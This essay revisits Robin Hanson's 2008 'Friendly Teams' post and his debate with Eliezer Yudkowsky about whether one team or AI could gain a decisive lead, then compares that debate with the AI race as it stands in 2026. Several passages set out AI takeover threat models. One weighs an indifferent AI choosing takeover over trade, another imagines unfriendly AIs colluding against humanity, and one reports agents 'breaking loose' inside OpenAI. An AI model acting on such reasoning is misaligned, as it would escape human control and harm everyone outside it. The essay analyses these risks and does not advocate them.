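# Robin Hanson's "Friendly Teams": would a small human team with a decisive lead treat the world well?

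## What Hanson asked in November 2008

In *Friendly Teams*, a short blog post published on 15 November 2008, the American economist Robin Hanson asked whether a small group of people could improve its own tools so fast that it became able to take over the world, and whether everyone else should then worry about how "friendly" the group was. He thought such a rise very unlikely. His main evidence was a 1960s computer laboratory that seemed to have every advantage but gained no such power. He ended by asking why anyone should expect an artificial intelligence (AI) to do what the laboratory could not.

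"Friendly Teams" was the third in a series of posts that began Hanson's long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky on *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog about errors in human reasoning. Hanson was an economist at George Mason University who had trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, thought there was a serious chance that one AI would become much more capable very quickly by improving itself, which the two came to call "foom". In 2013 MIRI turned the exchange into a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, whose first four chapters are Hanson's opening posts. The book also includes a transcript of a live debate from 2011, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a technical report by Yudkowsky.

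### The UberTool thought experiment

The first of them, *Fund UberTool?* (12 November), does not mention AI. Hanson says that one type of tool "aids" another when people use the first to improve the second. Some of these links form loops, as when A aids B, B aids C, C aids D and D aids A. A lathe cuts screws, for instance, and a more accurate screw goes into a more accurate lathe. When the loop is short and the links are strong, the whole set can improve quickly for a while, in what Hanson calls a storm of mutual improvement. Such storms usually end on their own. By his count, no more than three in human history were large and long enough to change the growth rate of the world economy substantially.

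That count draws on Hanson's earlier work, which describes growth as running at a steady rate for very long stretches and then jumping, with little warning, to a faster one. He lists perhaps four jumps: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Each new regime is a "growth mode", and whoever enters a new mode early will outgrow those still in the old one.

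Hanson then asks the reader to imagine being a venture capitalist. A company called UberTool has identified a set of tools that aid one another and wants millions to push them through a storm of mutual improvement. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements to itself and focus on making its own tool developers more productive. It plans to continue until it can "take over the world", by which Hanson means that its costs would be so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. That would come close to a decisive lead, an advantage large enough to let its holder take control of the world.

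Secrecy matters to the plan because a firm that sells its best tools as it develops them also makes its customers and rivals more productive, so it never pulls far ahead of them.

Investing in UberTool can make sense even if the company is unlikely to succeed. If success would pay $10 trillion, a $10 million stake breaks even at odds of one in a million. So Hanson asked only what it would take to convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the firm would have to be doing something comparable to the invention of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, and that farming was too low a bar. He added that he would distrust an UberTool that talked about return on investment, since people who believed in such a plan would not act that way.

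### Engelbart's laboratory

A day later, in *Engelbart as UberTool?*, Hanson gave a real example: Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute who is best known for the computer mouse. Hanson knew of nobody who had come closer to carrying out an UberTool plan. In a 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart had proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, and he already saw in some detail what they would look like.

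Historians of the laboratory describe its method, which Engelbart called "bootstrapping", in much the same way. Bardini and Friedewald's *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (2002) explains that the staff built a tool, tested it while they were still inventing it, and refined it. They write that the tool was meant to speed up the staff's own work first, so that they could build more sophisticated tools sooner. This makes the method an example of one of Hanson's loops.

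On 9 December 1968 Engelbart and his group showed the result, the On-Line System (NLS), to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. They gave the first public demonstration of a computer mouse and also showed on-screen editing, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Charles Irby, who later worked for Engelbart, remembered the audience as "spellbound". By 1969 the team had about 30 people.

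Hanson credits Engelbart with never suggesting that this team might take over the world, but asks what odds a sensible observer should have put on a takeover. One feature of the plan probably should have lowered those odds. According to *Douglas Carl Engelbart*, a history of his work, Engelbart wanted computers to augment people, not automate their work. The computer would strengthen people's ability to perceive, reason and communicate, and people would still do the inventing.

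### The argument of "Friendly Teams"

Hanson gave his own answer on 15 November, first explaining why Engelbart is a fair test. In the UberTool scenario, a small part of an old growth mode takes over most of the world because it has a head start on a new, faster one, much as humans displaced chimps, farmers displaced hunters and industry displaced farming. Engelbart had a long head start on a very general technology and a skilled team to exploit it. If those advantages are enough for a takeover, his group had a decent chance of displacing the industrial world, and people in that world had reason to wonder how friendly he was.

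Yet the group displaced nothing, and it dispersed after Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, though his ideas had a large legacy. Most important for Hanson, the tools do not seem to have made the team radically productive even at improving the tools, where a self-reinforcing loop should have shown up first.

Hanson doesn't think Engelbart just lacked some crucial idea. He doubts that travelling forward in time to watch a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools need more than a few key insights to be effective. They also need "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community" of people who build and use them. If he is right, UberTool's secrecy works against it, because keeping its improvements from outsiders also cuts it off from most of the small insights they would contribute.

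The history is more complicated than Hanson's paragraph suggests. Bardini and Friedewald report that several central NLS veterans, including Bill English and Jeff Rulifson, left in 1970–71 for Xerox's new research centre in Palo Alto. Engelbart had also volunteered his laboratory to run the information centre of the ARPANET, the Pentagon's computer network, hoping that its users would take up NLS, but most of them wanted a library. In 1972 he put the whole staff into compulsory weekly discussion groups, which brought out much resentment at how he ran the laboratory. He then offered to pay half the fee for anyone who wanted to attend Erhard Seminars Training, a self-help course. One staff member wrote that people elsewhere on the network regarded the laboratory as "somewhat of a joke". The laboratory declined over several years. It still housed the information centre in the mid-1970s, and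 Engelbart joined a company called Tymshare only in January 1977, according to the biographical note to his *The Augmented Knowledge Workshop*.

A defender of the UberTool scenario can therefore say that the laboratory failed for reasons that had little to do with tools. A single case with this many causes is weak evidence either way. But parts of the record fit Hanson's explanation. NLS's own mail system lost out on the network to simpler, weaker programs. In an October 1973 memo, Richard Watson, one of the laboratory's managers, admitted that the information centre often had to see the network's needs in NLS terms, and sometimes failed to meet them as a result. That is roughly what one would expect of a team that had refined its tools mainly for itself. And if those tools had made the team several times as productive as its rivals, it would probably have survived some bad meetings.

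Hanson concedes that small teams have at times suddenly acquired disproportionate power, and he is sure that associates who saw it coming used "the usual human ways" to judge how friendly the team was. But he cannot recall a case in which the power came from tools that rapidly improved one another. Some people worry that a small team of AI minds, or a single one, will find a way to improve itself rapidly and take over the world. Hanson asks why that worry is reasonable if the UberTool scenario is not.

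Hanson's argument is more a challenge than a proof. He argues that the two stories have the same structure and the human one has a poor record, so anyone who believes the AI one should explain the difference. Yudkowsky believed he could explain it by how directly a mind's output feeds back into the mind itself. He immediately asked in the comments what separated Engelbart from the two earlier occasions on which a "world takeover" had succeeded. In a post four days later, he identified the first takeover as the first molecule that copied itself. The second was apparently the human brain; he did not mean farming or industry. In *Setting the Stage*, on 18 November, Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI (one that people program directly, without copying a brain) would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He took Yudkowsky's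 figure to be over 10%.

Hanson's remark about small teams is one sentence long, and he does not follow it up. He does not name a team, say what the usual human ways of judging friendliness are or whether they worked, or examine how any group behaved once it had power. Despite its title, the post is almost entirely about whether a takeover could happen. The title may have been a late choice, since the post's web address begins with a misspelling of Engelbart's name.

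Readers later tried to supply the missing examples in the comments on *[SEQ RERUN] A Few Background Posts by Robin Hanson*, a page on the forum LessWrong. One suggested the atomic bomb of August 1945, but someone objected that the United States was not a small team. In another comment, a reader cited generals who stage coups and elected leaders who legislate themselves unlimited power, and argued that a hostile AI would be much more like a dictator than a firm. Someone replied that a general needs at least the tacit cooperation of an army. None of these examples is a clear case of tools improving tools, so they don't refute Hanson's historical claim. The coups are relevant, though, to the question he passed over of how people act when they suddenly gain power.

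### What "friendly" meant

The word "friendly" caused trouble almost at once because Hanson used it more loosely than Yudkowsky did. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" as a technical term for an AI whose final goals and conduct are good for people, however powerful it is. On 16 November, in *Friendliness Factors*, Hanson listed conditions that make the best competitor in a race pull further ahead of the rest, and used "unfriendly" to describe an innovation that let one competitor severely dominate all the others.

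Yudkowsky objected that this was not what he meant. He wrote that a mind more powerful than any other could still be Friendly if it did not go around killing people or telling them what to do. He asked whether Hanson was assuming that a superior position automatically leads to domineering behaviour, and wondered whether Hanson knew his views. He thought "Local vs. Global Takeoff" would have been a better title. Hanson apologised and reworded the sentence to say that one competitor's dominance forces other people to worry about its friendliness, rather than equating dominance with unfriendliness. With that change, Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list.

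The edit separated how large a lead someone has from what they do with it, but left open whether the conduct in question was the team's or the machine's. Hanson took that up on 5 December in *Friendly Projects vs. Products*, which discusses projects to create new minds. These might be AIs or emulations (working copies of human brains that run on computers). "Project friendliness" concerns whether the people in the race will end up as winners and losers, and how the winners will treat the losers. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Friendly Projects vs. Products* describes it as whether a project benefits only its creators or its competitors as well. "Product friendliness" concerns whether the minds themselves will cooperate with their makers or rebel. Hanson said it had not been clear to him which kind people mainly meant when they spoke of friendly AI, and Yudkowsky told him that they meant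 product friendliness.

"Friendly Teams" is about the first kind of friendliness, as its concern is how Engelbart's group would have treated everyone outside it. Either kind can exist without the other, because a considerate team may build a machine that turns on it and a ruthless team may build an obedient one. Product friendliness, as Hanson defined it, also does not quite match Yudkowsky's term. An AI that loyally helped its makers subjugate everyone else would count as a friendly product, but Yudkowsky would not have called it Friendly.

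## Could one team pull far ahead of everyone else?

In *Friendliness Factors*, Hanson begins with several firms competing to make an ordinary product, such as the next lawnmower or mobile phone, and asks how far the best will finish ahead of the second best, the average and the worst. He lists fifteen factors in no particular order, but they can be grouped fairly well by how they affect the gap.

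| Effect | Factors |
| --- | --- |
| Widen the gap | Unequal resources; cumulative advantage; resources that cost little to grab and defend; more time or money spent before the result; lumpy design; legal barriers to sharing; buyers who are very sensitive to quality |
| Narrow the gap | Interdependence; information leaks; shared standards; antitrust |
| Soften losing | Sharing deals; separate niches in which several competitors can survive |
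| Work both ways | Number of competitors; users' preference for whatever product others use |

Lumpy design matters most for the argument with Yudkowsky. A design is lumpy when its quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones, so a competitor who gets those few right ends up far ahead. Hanson was arguing that tools are not lumpy when he explained Engelbart's failure by saying they need thousands of small insights. With cumulative advantage, winning one round helps a competitor win the next, so a small early lead can grow.

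Information leaks reduce a leader's advantage. The more rivals can find out about the leader's work, the more of it they copy, and shared standards make what they find easier to use. Interdependence also narrows the gap, because when firms buy parts from one another, some of the winner's gain goes to its suppliers. Society uses antitrust to stop a few competitors from winning too much. Sharing deals need not change who wins, but firms that own large stakes in each other mind losing less and may share more of what they know.

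As a rough illustration that is not Hanson's, suppose each rival's quality is a random draw from a normal distribution (the bell curve). The expected gap between the best and second best is about 1.13 standard deviations with two rivals but only 0.54 with ten, although the leader's expected margin over the average rises from 0.56 to 1.54. A crowded race therefore tends to produce a winner who is well above the typical competitor but has someone close behind.

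Now suppose that quality is the average of *m* independent design choices, all equally variable. Its standard deviation falls as 1/√*m*, so a product that depends on 400 small choices has a tenth of the spread of one that depends on 4 large ones, and the leader's expected gap is also a tenth as big. This holds only if the choices are independent. If one early decision settles hundreds of later ones, the design is still lumpy, even if it has many parts.

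### Hanson's reading of history

Hanson thinks that the big races of the past became less lopsided over time. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, while far more of the losers survived the transitions to farming and industry. He had set out the figures in a June 2008 post, *History of Transition Inequality* (originally "Singularity Inequality"). Everyone now alive descends from a few thousand people at most at some point in human prehistory. The first farmers were less dominant. In Europe, Africa and Bali, invading farmers made up only about 20–50% of the population after the transition, because the locals learned their methods fast enough to survive.

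For industry he looks at Western Europe, which had about 18% of the world's people in 1500. He doubts that more than half of people today descend from them, and so puts their gain at less than a factor of 2.5. (Half divided by 18% is nearer 2.8, but that hardly affects the trend.)

The next day, in *Outside View of Singularity*, he offered three possible reasons. The economy now doubles in fewer generations, so a leading group has fewer in which to outbreed the rest before others catch up. People can also pass on an insight without their descendants replacing everyone else's. And interdependent groups find it harder to displace one another. Britain started the industrial revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained more relative to outsiders. He concluded that the next transition should bring only moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement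 AI taking over the world".

Hanson expected rapid change, but he thought a large part of the world would speed up together. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he named machine intelligence as a technology that could bring the next jump in growth, and he expected the economy to double every week to month afterwards. He gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the pattern of past growth jumps would not continue roughly as before.

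Counting descendants is an odd way to measure a takeover. Hanson concedes that Western Europe gained more in GDP, and one of his readers objected that inequality of power is what matters. European states ruled much of the world by 1900, whatever their share of its ancestry. Hanson also admits that his point about generations depends on how long a generation lasts, and software can copy itself very quickly. Another reader noted that farming and industrial methods were hard to keep secret, whereas a company can keep an AI's code on its own servers. That would weaken the factor Hanson relied on most.

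Yudkowsky objected to the comparison itself. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, he described a problem he called "reference class tennis", in which each side picks a different set of past events as relevant and gets a different forecast. Hanson thought some sets were better grounded than others. He drew his from research on economic growth, whose concepts thousands of researchers had tested over decades, while Yudkowsky had largely developed his own concepts.

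### Yudkowsky's two takeovers

In *The First World Takeover*, Yudkowsky describes a universe in which, for nine billion years, nothing built on earlier successes. A star that burned longer did not pass its qualities on to other stars. Then the first replicator appeared, a molecule or cycle of molecules that copied itself with occasional errors. Some of the faulty copies were better at copying, and errors in those copies produced still better ones. Nothing else was carrying out a cumulative search like this, so there was nothing outside the process to trade improvements with, and a handful of atoms ended up shaping everything that has lived since.

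Hanson replied that he disagreed with nothing important in this history. What he doubted was that AI belonged with the replicator.

Yudkowsky put it there because evolution improves animals but animals hardly ever improve evolution, with sexual reproduction a rare exception. Similarly, people have improved their tools and sciences, but their brains have stayed much the same. An AI that could rewrite itself would be improving the part that makes the improvements. So when he added to Hanson's list, he gave most weight to "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output feeds into its own next round of work. He thought recursivity and cumulative advantage together explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. Hanson answered that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and could not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

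Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, where *k* is the average number of further fissions each fission sets off. For a self-improving team, *k* is roughly how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. If *k* is 0.5, one improvement leads to a total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which never exceeds 2. If *k* stays above 1, the total keeps growing until something else stops it. This is why he expected a self-improving AI to improve either very little or very rapidly.

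In *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive* he argues that the laboratory's *k* was far below 1. Cutting and pasting on a screen helped people write up their ideas but did little to help them come up with new ones. If Engelbart overestimated the share of work spent fighting the typewriter by a factor of ten, a hoped-for gain of 20% would be only 2%.

The team also depends on other people's work. Yudkowsky points out that if a team makes only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own productivity speeds up its progress by 0.5%. The other 99% comes from chip makers, programmers and scientists elsewhere, and the team's rivals can use most of that too. He adds that a 50% boost leading to a further 10% and then 1% will not beat a world with a thousand times as many brains. Those gains compound to about 67%.

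Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have achieved an UberTool takeover. Yudkowsky thought the result would be different if the tool were itself a mind, able to do more and more of the intellectual work that outsiders had been doing.

### How much could a team do for itself?

Yudkowsky explored this difference in stages in *Total Nano Domination*, posted the next day. He first imagined a factory that could build almost anything from atoms, including solar cells and copies of itself. Its owner would no longer need to buy parts or power, and could improve the whole chain of production privately. Yudkowsky was still willing to believe that no country would suddenly pull ahead. Machines would become able to make 50%, then 90%, then 99% of their own parts, with rivals close behind at each step, and people would still have to design and debug whatever the factories built.

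He then supposes that the engineers are themselves emulations running 10,000 times faster than human brains, so that fifty minutes is nearly a year of their time. Suppose one country finds a way to make its emulations think 50% faster, and has it for fifty minutes before anyone else. Its emulations get about half a year of extra work done. If they use that time to find two more improvements of the same size, they will run more than three times as fast as their rivals.

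Yudkowsky wanted this to show that a race becomes less stable as competitors bring more of their supply chain and research in-house, even if they all start level. He did not offer it as a forecast. He expected an AI race to be even less stable, partly because a few insights would matter more and partly because AI projects had too little in common to trade improvements easily. A close race would not have reassured him either, because several unfriendly AIs could keep pace, make a deal with each other and disregard humanity.

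Hanson's reply, *Dreams of Autarky*, consists mostly of extracts from an essay he wrote in 1999. Autarky is self-sufficiency, and he thinks futurists expect too much of it because people still picture their ideal community as a small, independent tribe. Many imagine space colonies that supply nearly all their own needs, although colonies under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier and hardly anyone wants to build those. Hanson expects small groups that trade to stay far ahead of small isolated ones, even as both become more capable.

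In the comments, Hanson added that automation would not have to make production local, because each group could automate its own speciality and trade the results. Yudkowsky pointed out that computers usually do hard calculations on their own general-purpose chips instead of sending them to distant specialists. Hanson replied that computing and manufacturing are probably each well adapted to present conditions, and asked whether anyone really knows which way those conditions will change.

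I think the crux is how far a leading team can rely on its own progress rather than on progress made by others. Hanson put the odds of a sudden takeover at under 1% and took Yudkowsky to put them at over 10%, and the gap largely reflects their different guesses about this. In their live debate in 2011, Yudkowsky argued for the broader claim that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs, and Hanson argued against it.

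### The race in late 2026

So far the leading AI companies have stayed close together. Zvi (2026) reports in *AI #195* that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, and was three points behind on another index.

The followers are not far behind either. Many of them release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each model's score and looked up when a public proprietary model had first reached it. On 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months in May 2026, up from its estimate of three months the previous October.

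Open models are further behind on some skills. Barry estimates a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly. Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models* compares 17 benchmarks and gives a lag of 8 to 10 months on those with private questions, against 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the public scores may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

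Gaps of three to ten months roughly fit Hanson's account of leaky information and many competitors. They are weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, who predicted a sudden lead only after an AI had passed some threshold. In 2016, Yudkowsky gave a rough test in a comment on a post by the economist Caplan (2016), who thought Hanson had won the debate. Yudkowsky said he would be "pretty shocked" if life were going on as usual two years after an AI passed a one-hour, no-holds-barred Turing test (in which a machine must pass as human) covering every ability that such a conversation could test. The two years do not start until an AI passes on all of those abilities.

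The leading laboratories may also be further ahead than their public models suggest, since, as Raschka notes, they may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, and that the company did not begin to admit this until the end of July. If they are right, outsiders can be two months late in learning what a laboratory's systems have done, a delay not much shorter than the measured lag of the best open-weight model.

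Some of the leaks that help other teams catch up may be closing. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that a crackdown on distillation, along with export controls on chips, could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. The crackdown would reduce information leaks and the export controls would make resources more unequal, and both factors are on Hanson's list.

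Antitrust law could also work differently from how Hanson imagined. He listed it as something that stops one competitor from winning too much. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, that chatbot subscribers had sued the four companies over their leaders' public support for slowing AI development. The plaintiffs want to use antitrust law against an alleged agreement between rivals to slow down together, but such an agreement might keep any one of them from racing ahead.

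No leading laboratory has come close to absorbing its whole supply chain, and all of them still need outside chips, electricity and money. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4, and that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A laboratory whose AI discovers a better method must still find machines to run it on. But better software can get more out of the same chips, and software is the part of the supply chain that AI researchers can most easily improve themselves.

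AI agents already do a good deal of AI research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that, by another of the company's measures, agents do three days' work for every day of work its human researchers do.

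OpenAI does not expect its overall progress to speed up nearly as much. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), it says research has many potential bottlenecks and people still set the priorities and judge the results. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The bottlenecks limit how much agents can speed up research. Suppose agents could do 46% of a laboratory's work instantly, which is far more than OpenAI reports, while the rest took as long as before. Research would go about 1.9 times as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Most of the gain comes when nearly all the work is automated, so modest gains today do not rule out very large ones later. Yudkowsky made much the same point in 2008, writing that automating one operation is only a marginal improvement while people still control many of the others.

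A lead would also become more valuable. If research ran at ten times its present speed, a laboratory three months ahead of its rivals would have a lead equal to two and a half years of research at today's pace. But research could not run more than ten times faster if a tenth of the work today consisted of waiting for chips, training runs or human decisions.

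## What the winners would do with their power

Hanson expected a team that pulled far ahead to behave much as successful firms do today. Most conflicts now take place within "systems of peace and property", as Hanson (2008) wrote in *Total Tech Wars* on 29 November, and the winners rarely hurt others much by spending their gains. When one phone maker beats another, the losing firm's owners lose money, but nobody seizes their houses or stops them from starting a new firm.

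In his post of 5 December on friendly projects and products, Hanson applied this to the race to build new minds. He thought such a race would usually leave tolerable inequality. If a larger gap seemed likely, the rivals could merge, share information or buy shares in each other. He illustrated buying shares with Imperial, a board game in which the players are bankers who lend to warring nations. When another nation threatens one that a player controls, the player can fight or buy control of the attacker.

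Competing laboratories might be less likely to cut corners if they owned shares in each other. Suppose two laboratories are competing for a $100 billion prize and each owns 40% of the other. The winner keeps $60 billion and the loser gets $40 billion, so the difference between winning and losing falls from $100 billion to $20 billion.

Hanson thought the main obstacle to such deals was the distrust that hampers all human cooperation. He did not discuss the risk that a winner with a decisive lead could refuse to pay its shareholders, whose claims depend on courts to enforce them. Cross-ownership therefore works best for moderate leads, which Hanson thought much more likely. Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that AI could concentrate global power in a way that undermines vital political institutions. If that happened,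 the winners would be weakening the system Hanson relied on to restrain them.

### When a race becomes a war

Hanson's one large exception to this peaceful picture was total war, in which each side believes that the other wants complete victory, that surrender is unacceptable, and that one side's gain is always the other's loss. Each then refuses to cooperate, tolerates little dissent or luxury at home, and puts everything into growing and fighting. Hanson called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because a total war "exists exactly when any substantial group believes it exists". The war may be quiet for a long time, because a side may do best by building up its economy and turning its resources into weapons only at the end.

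Hanson accepted that new minds could set off a total war. A group that suddenly learned how to emulate brains could gain enormous wealth, and if it thought it was in a total war, it might turn the breakthrough into an overwhelming military advantage. The speed of the gain would depend on which part of the technology came last. If brain scans and models were good enough well before computers were cheap, emulations would replace human workers gradually as computing costs fell. But if the last piece of the model arrived when computing already cost far less than human wages, whoever found it would gain at once.

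The winners might not be the people who made the discovery. Hanson was partly answering comments by Carl Shulman, who doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave such a firm in private hands. *SIAI CV critique*, an early attack on the plans of Yudkowsky's institute, similarly predicted that if the institute built a true AI first, the US government would take over the project and threaten the staff with prison if they carried on. If so, outsiders would need to judge the friendliness of the government rather than that of the inventors.

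Hanson thought people were too quick to see technology as war. He wrote that governments have wasted money on many projects to win technological races, partly because they overestimate the advantage of being first. He argued that every big technology lets some people win big, so anyone who thought AI would lead to total war needed to explain what made it different. He also worried that careless talk of such a war could help start one.

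Yudkowsky found the phrase "total tech war" inflammatory and preferred "winner-take-all". In *Singletons Rule OK*, posted the next day, he defined a winner-take-all technology as one that, other things being equal, tends to give one party the option of becoming a singleton, Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. The term doesn't imply anything about whether the party takes that option or what it does afterwards.

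In comments on Hanson's post he described three landscapes that a technology might have.

| Landscape | If teams keep their technology secret | If teams share it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smooth | No team dominates | No team dominates |
| Steep | One team pulls ahead and dominates | No team dominates |
| Cliffs | One team gets the option of taking over | One team still gets the option |

Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, was probably steep and that AI had cliffs. He said that only the steep landscape allows self-fulfilling prophecies, because there the result depends on whether the teams share, which depends on what they expect of each other. On a smooth landscape, no team dominates even if everyone expects one to and hoards as a result. Where there are cliffs, whoever makes the next discovery can take over, even if the teams have shared everything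 until then. A team might also leave the sharing agreement and keep watching what the others publish.

This is correct about who ends up dominant, but Hanson was talking about war. Two groups on a smooth landscape can still fight a ruinous war if each wrongly believes the other is about to take over. Hanson's example was a person who plans to step on an ant. The person may not think of this as war, but could be badly hurt after announcing the plan and underestimating how the ant can respond. If AIs cannot easily take over the world, a project that says its AI will do so could cause a serious and needless conflict.

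Yudkowsky thought it unfair to describe his plans as war. He wrote that he did not see all dealings with the world as zero-sum, and that he cooperated with it whenever he shopped at a supermarket. Hanson granted that the builders might gather a large coalition, design the AI not to favour themselves, and feel forced to act because other projects would otherwise take over. He said he might well join them, but he still thought the plan would sound like a declaration of total war to everyone else.

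### Ten or a thousand

Yudkowsky also asked what an AI that cared nothing for people would do if it could take over. He supposed that trading with humanity was worth 10 to the AI and taking over the universe was worth 1,000, so the AI would take over.

If failure would leave the AI with nothing, the attempt is worthwhile at any chance of success above 1%. If the AI would lose 1,000 by failing, it needs a chance slightly better than even. Punishment can therefore deter such an AI, but only while people are strong enough to inflict it.

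These payoffs depend on the AI's indifference. An agent that counted the harm to people as a loss of 995 would get only 5 from a takeover and would prefer to trade. Yudkowsky had already said that a mind that powerful could still be Friendly. Hanson replied that an AI that saw itself in a total war would of course fight, but that Yudkowsky had not yet defined "unfriendly". The comparison shows why an AI's goals would matter a great deal once it had a decisive lead, but it gives no reason to expect any particular goals. We can also infer little from it about human winners, because they are seldom wholly indifferent to other people.

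Yudkowsky was more afraid of a world with no single decision-maker. If many parties could attack one another, he expected them to waste huge resources on defence and race to seize the rest of the universe. He also feared that nobody could stop a sadist from torturing captive minds in a remote star system. If AI had no cliffs, he would have wanted emulations to set up a common constitution under majority control. A reader of the post replied that any absolute power was terrifying, however people controlled it. Hanson accepted that people might want a single decision-maker if they could choose what kind, but he was wary of the war that creating one might require.

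### Would good intentions be enough?

Hanson was fairly confident about product friendliness, since the people who build a new mind have strong reasons to keep it from rebelling. But he thought some regulation might be justified if a machine could be extremely destructive, because its makers might receive most of the gains from success while bearing only a small part of the losses from failure. Still, he thought the most likely cause of a rebellion was poor judgement by makers who overestimated their control.

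When Yudkowsky told him that this was the main concern, Hanson added that the danger came from the most biased project leaders. If all the leaders took the problem seriously, they would isolate their machines, test the machines' values and slow down enough to keep track of progress, but a few careless leaders could cause trouble. If each of 20 projects had an independent 5% chance of having a badly overconfident leader, the chance of at least one such leader would be 64%. Yudkowsky hoped to design a solution and persuade others to use it. Hanson suggested that prediction markets, in which people bet on what will happen, might do more to produce a consensus that project leaders would believe.

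The makers' incentive to prevent a rebellion only helps with faults they can find. Yudkowsky wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why* (11 December 2008) that testing cannot guarantee that an AI has taken on the intended values, and that good intentions are "not only common, they're cheap". He expected that, by default, researchers with shallow insights would build an AI that improved itself haphazardly, and that its values might drift as it did so. Eventually it would become clever enough to modify itself without altering its values, which would then stay fixed forever, even if nobody had wanted them.

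At that time Yudkowsky still hoped that a team with much deeper insight could build a Friendly AI first. He later lost most of that hope. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls a post from April 2022, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem (how to make an AI pursue the goals its makers intend) "or even try very hard". In 2025 he and Nate Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On its website, they answer no to the question *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?* They write that modern techniques do not produce AIs that do what their operators intend, so the builders' good character does not make the AI good. They compare AI engineers unfavourably with the operators of the Chernobyl nuclear reactor, who neglected their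 safety manuals but had such manuals and a well-understood device.

Asterisk's review *More Was Possible* says that roughly the first two-thirds of the book tells the story that Yudkowsky and others worked out mostly between 2005 and 2008. Yudkowsky's view of who could succeed has changed the most. In 2008 he thought it mattered a great deal whether the leading team had enough insight, but by 2025 he thought no team was close.

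If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the question Hanson raised about Engelbart's group hardly matters for superintelligence, because nobody would control it. But their conclusion depends on the machines failing to obey. A laboratory that learned to make a very powerful AI follow its orders would solve much of the problem of product friendliness, but everyone else would then have to worry about what the laboratory did with the AI.

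### Whose values would the AI have?

Yudkowsky did not want even a successful and well-meaning team to choose its AI's values. He wrote that the builders should not give the AI a list of things they thought were good, such as libertarianism, socialism or making people happy. His alternative was coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which he had described in 2004.

CEV starts from a reflective equilibrium, the set of values someone would settle on after thinking them through and resolving the conflicts between them. The first AI would work out the equilibria that the human species might reach, combine them, find what had the most coherent support, and write new code to carry that out. The new code would then replace the first AI. The builders would choose this procedure but not its result. Yudkowsky hoped that a superintelligence would give the world better rules, fade into the background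 and vanish once nobody needed it, but he said he could not program in even this wish.

Hanson objected that wanting whatever a fair process chooses is still a want, and that the builders would be giving the AI their own want. He said many people would see an attempt to put them under the AI's control as "an act of war against them", even if the builders thought the world should be grateful.

Yudkowsky answered that someone who divides a pie into three equal shares is not on the same moral level as someone who takes it all, even though both are doing what they want. He wrote that Hanson's reasoning would make George Washington just a tyrant who wanted democracy. A reader objected that Washington had led a violent war of secession, helped to replace the existing constitution unlawfully and crushed a rebellion by farmers.

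Yudkowsky was right that a fair procedure is morally better than a selfish one, but other people may still have reason to resist. Almost nobody could check whether a secret project had extrapolated their wishes correctly, or whether it was running coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) at all, whereas the people waiting for pie can watch someone cut it.

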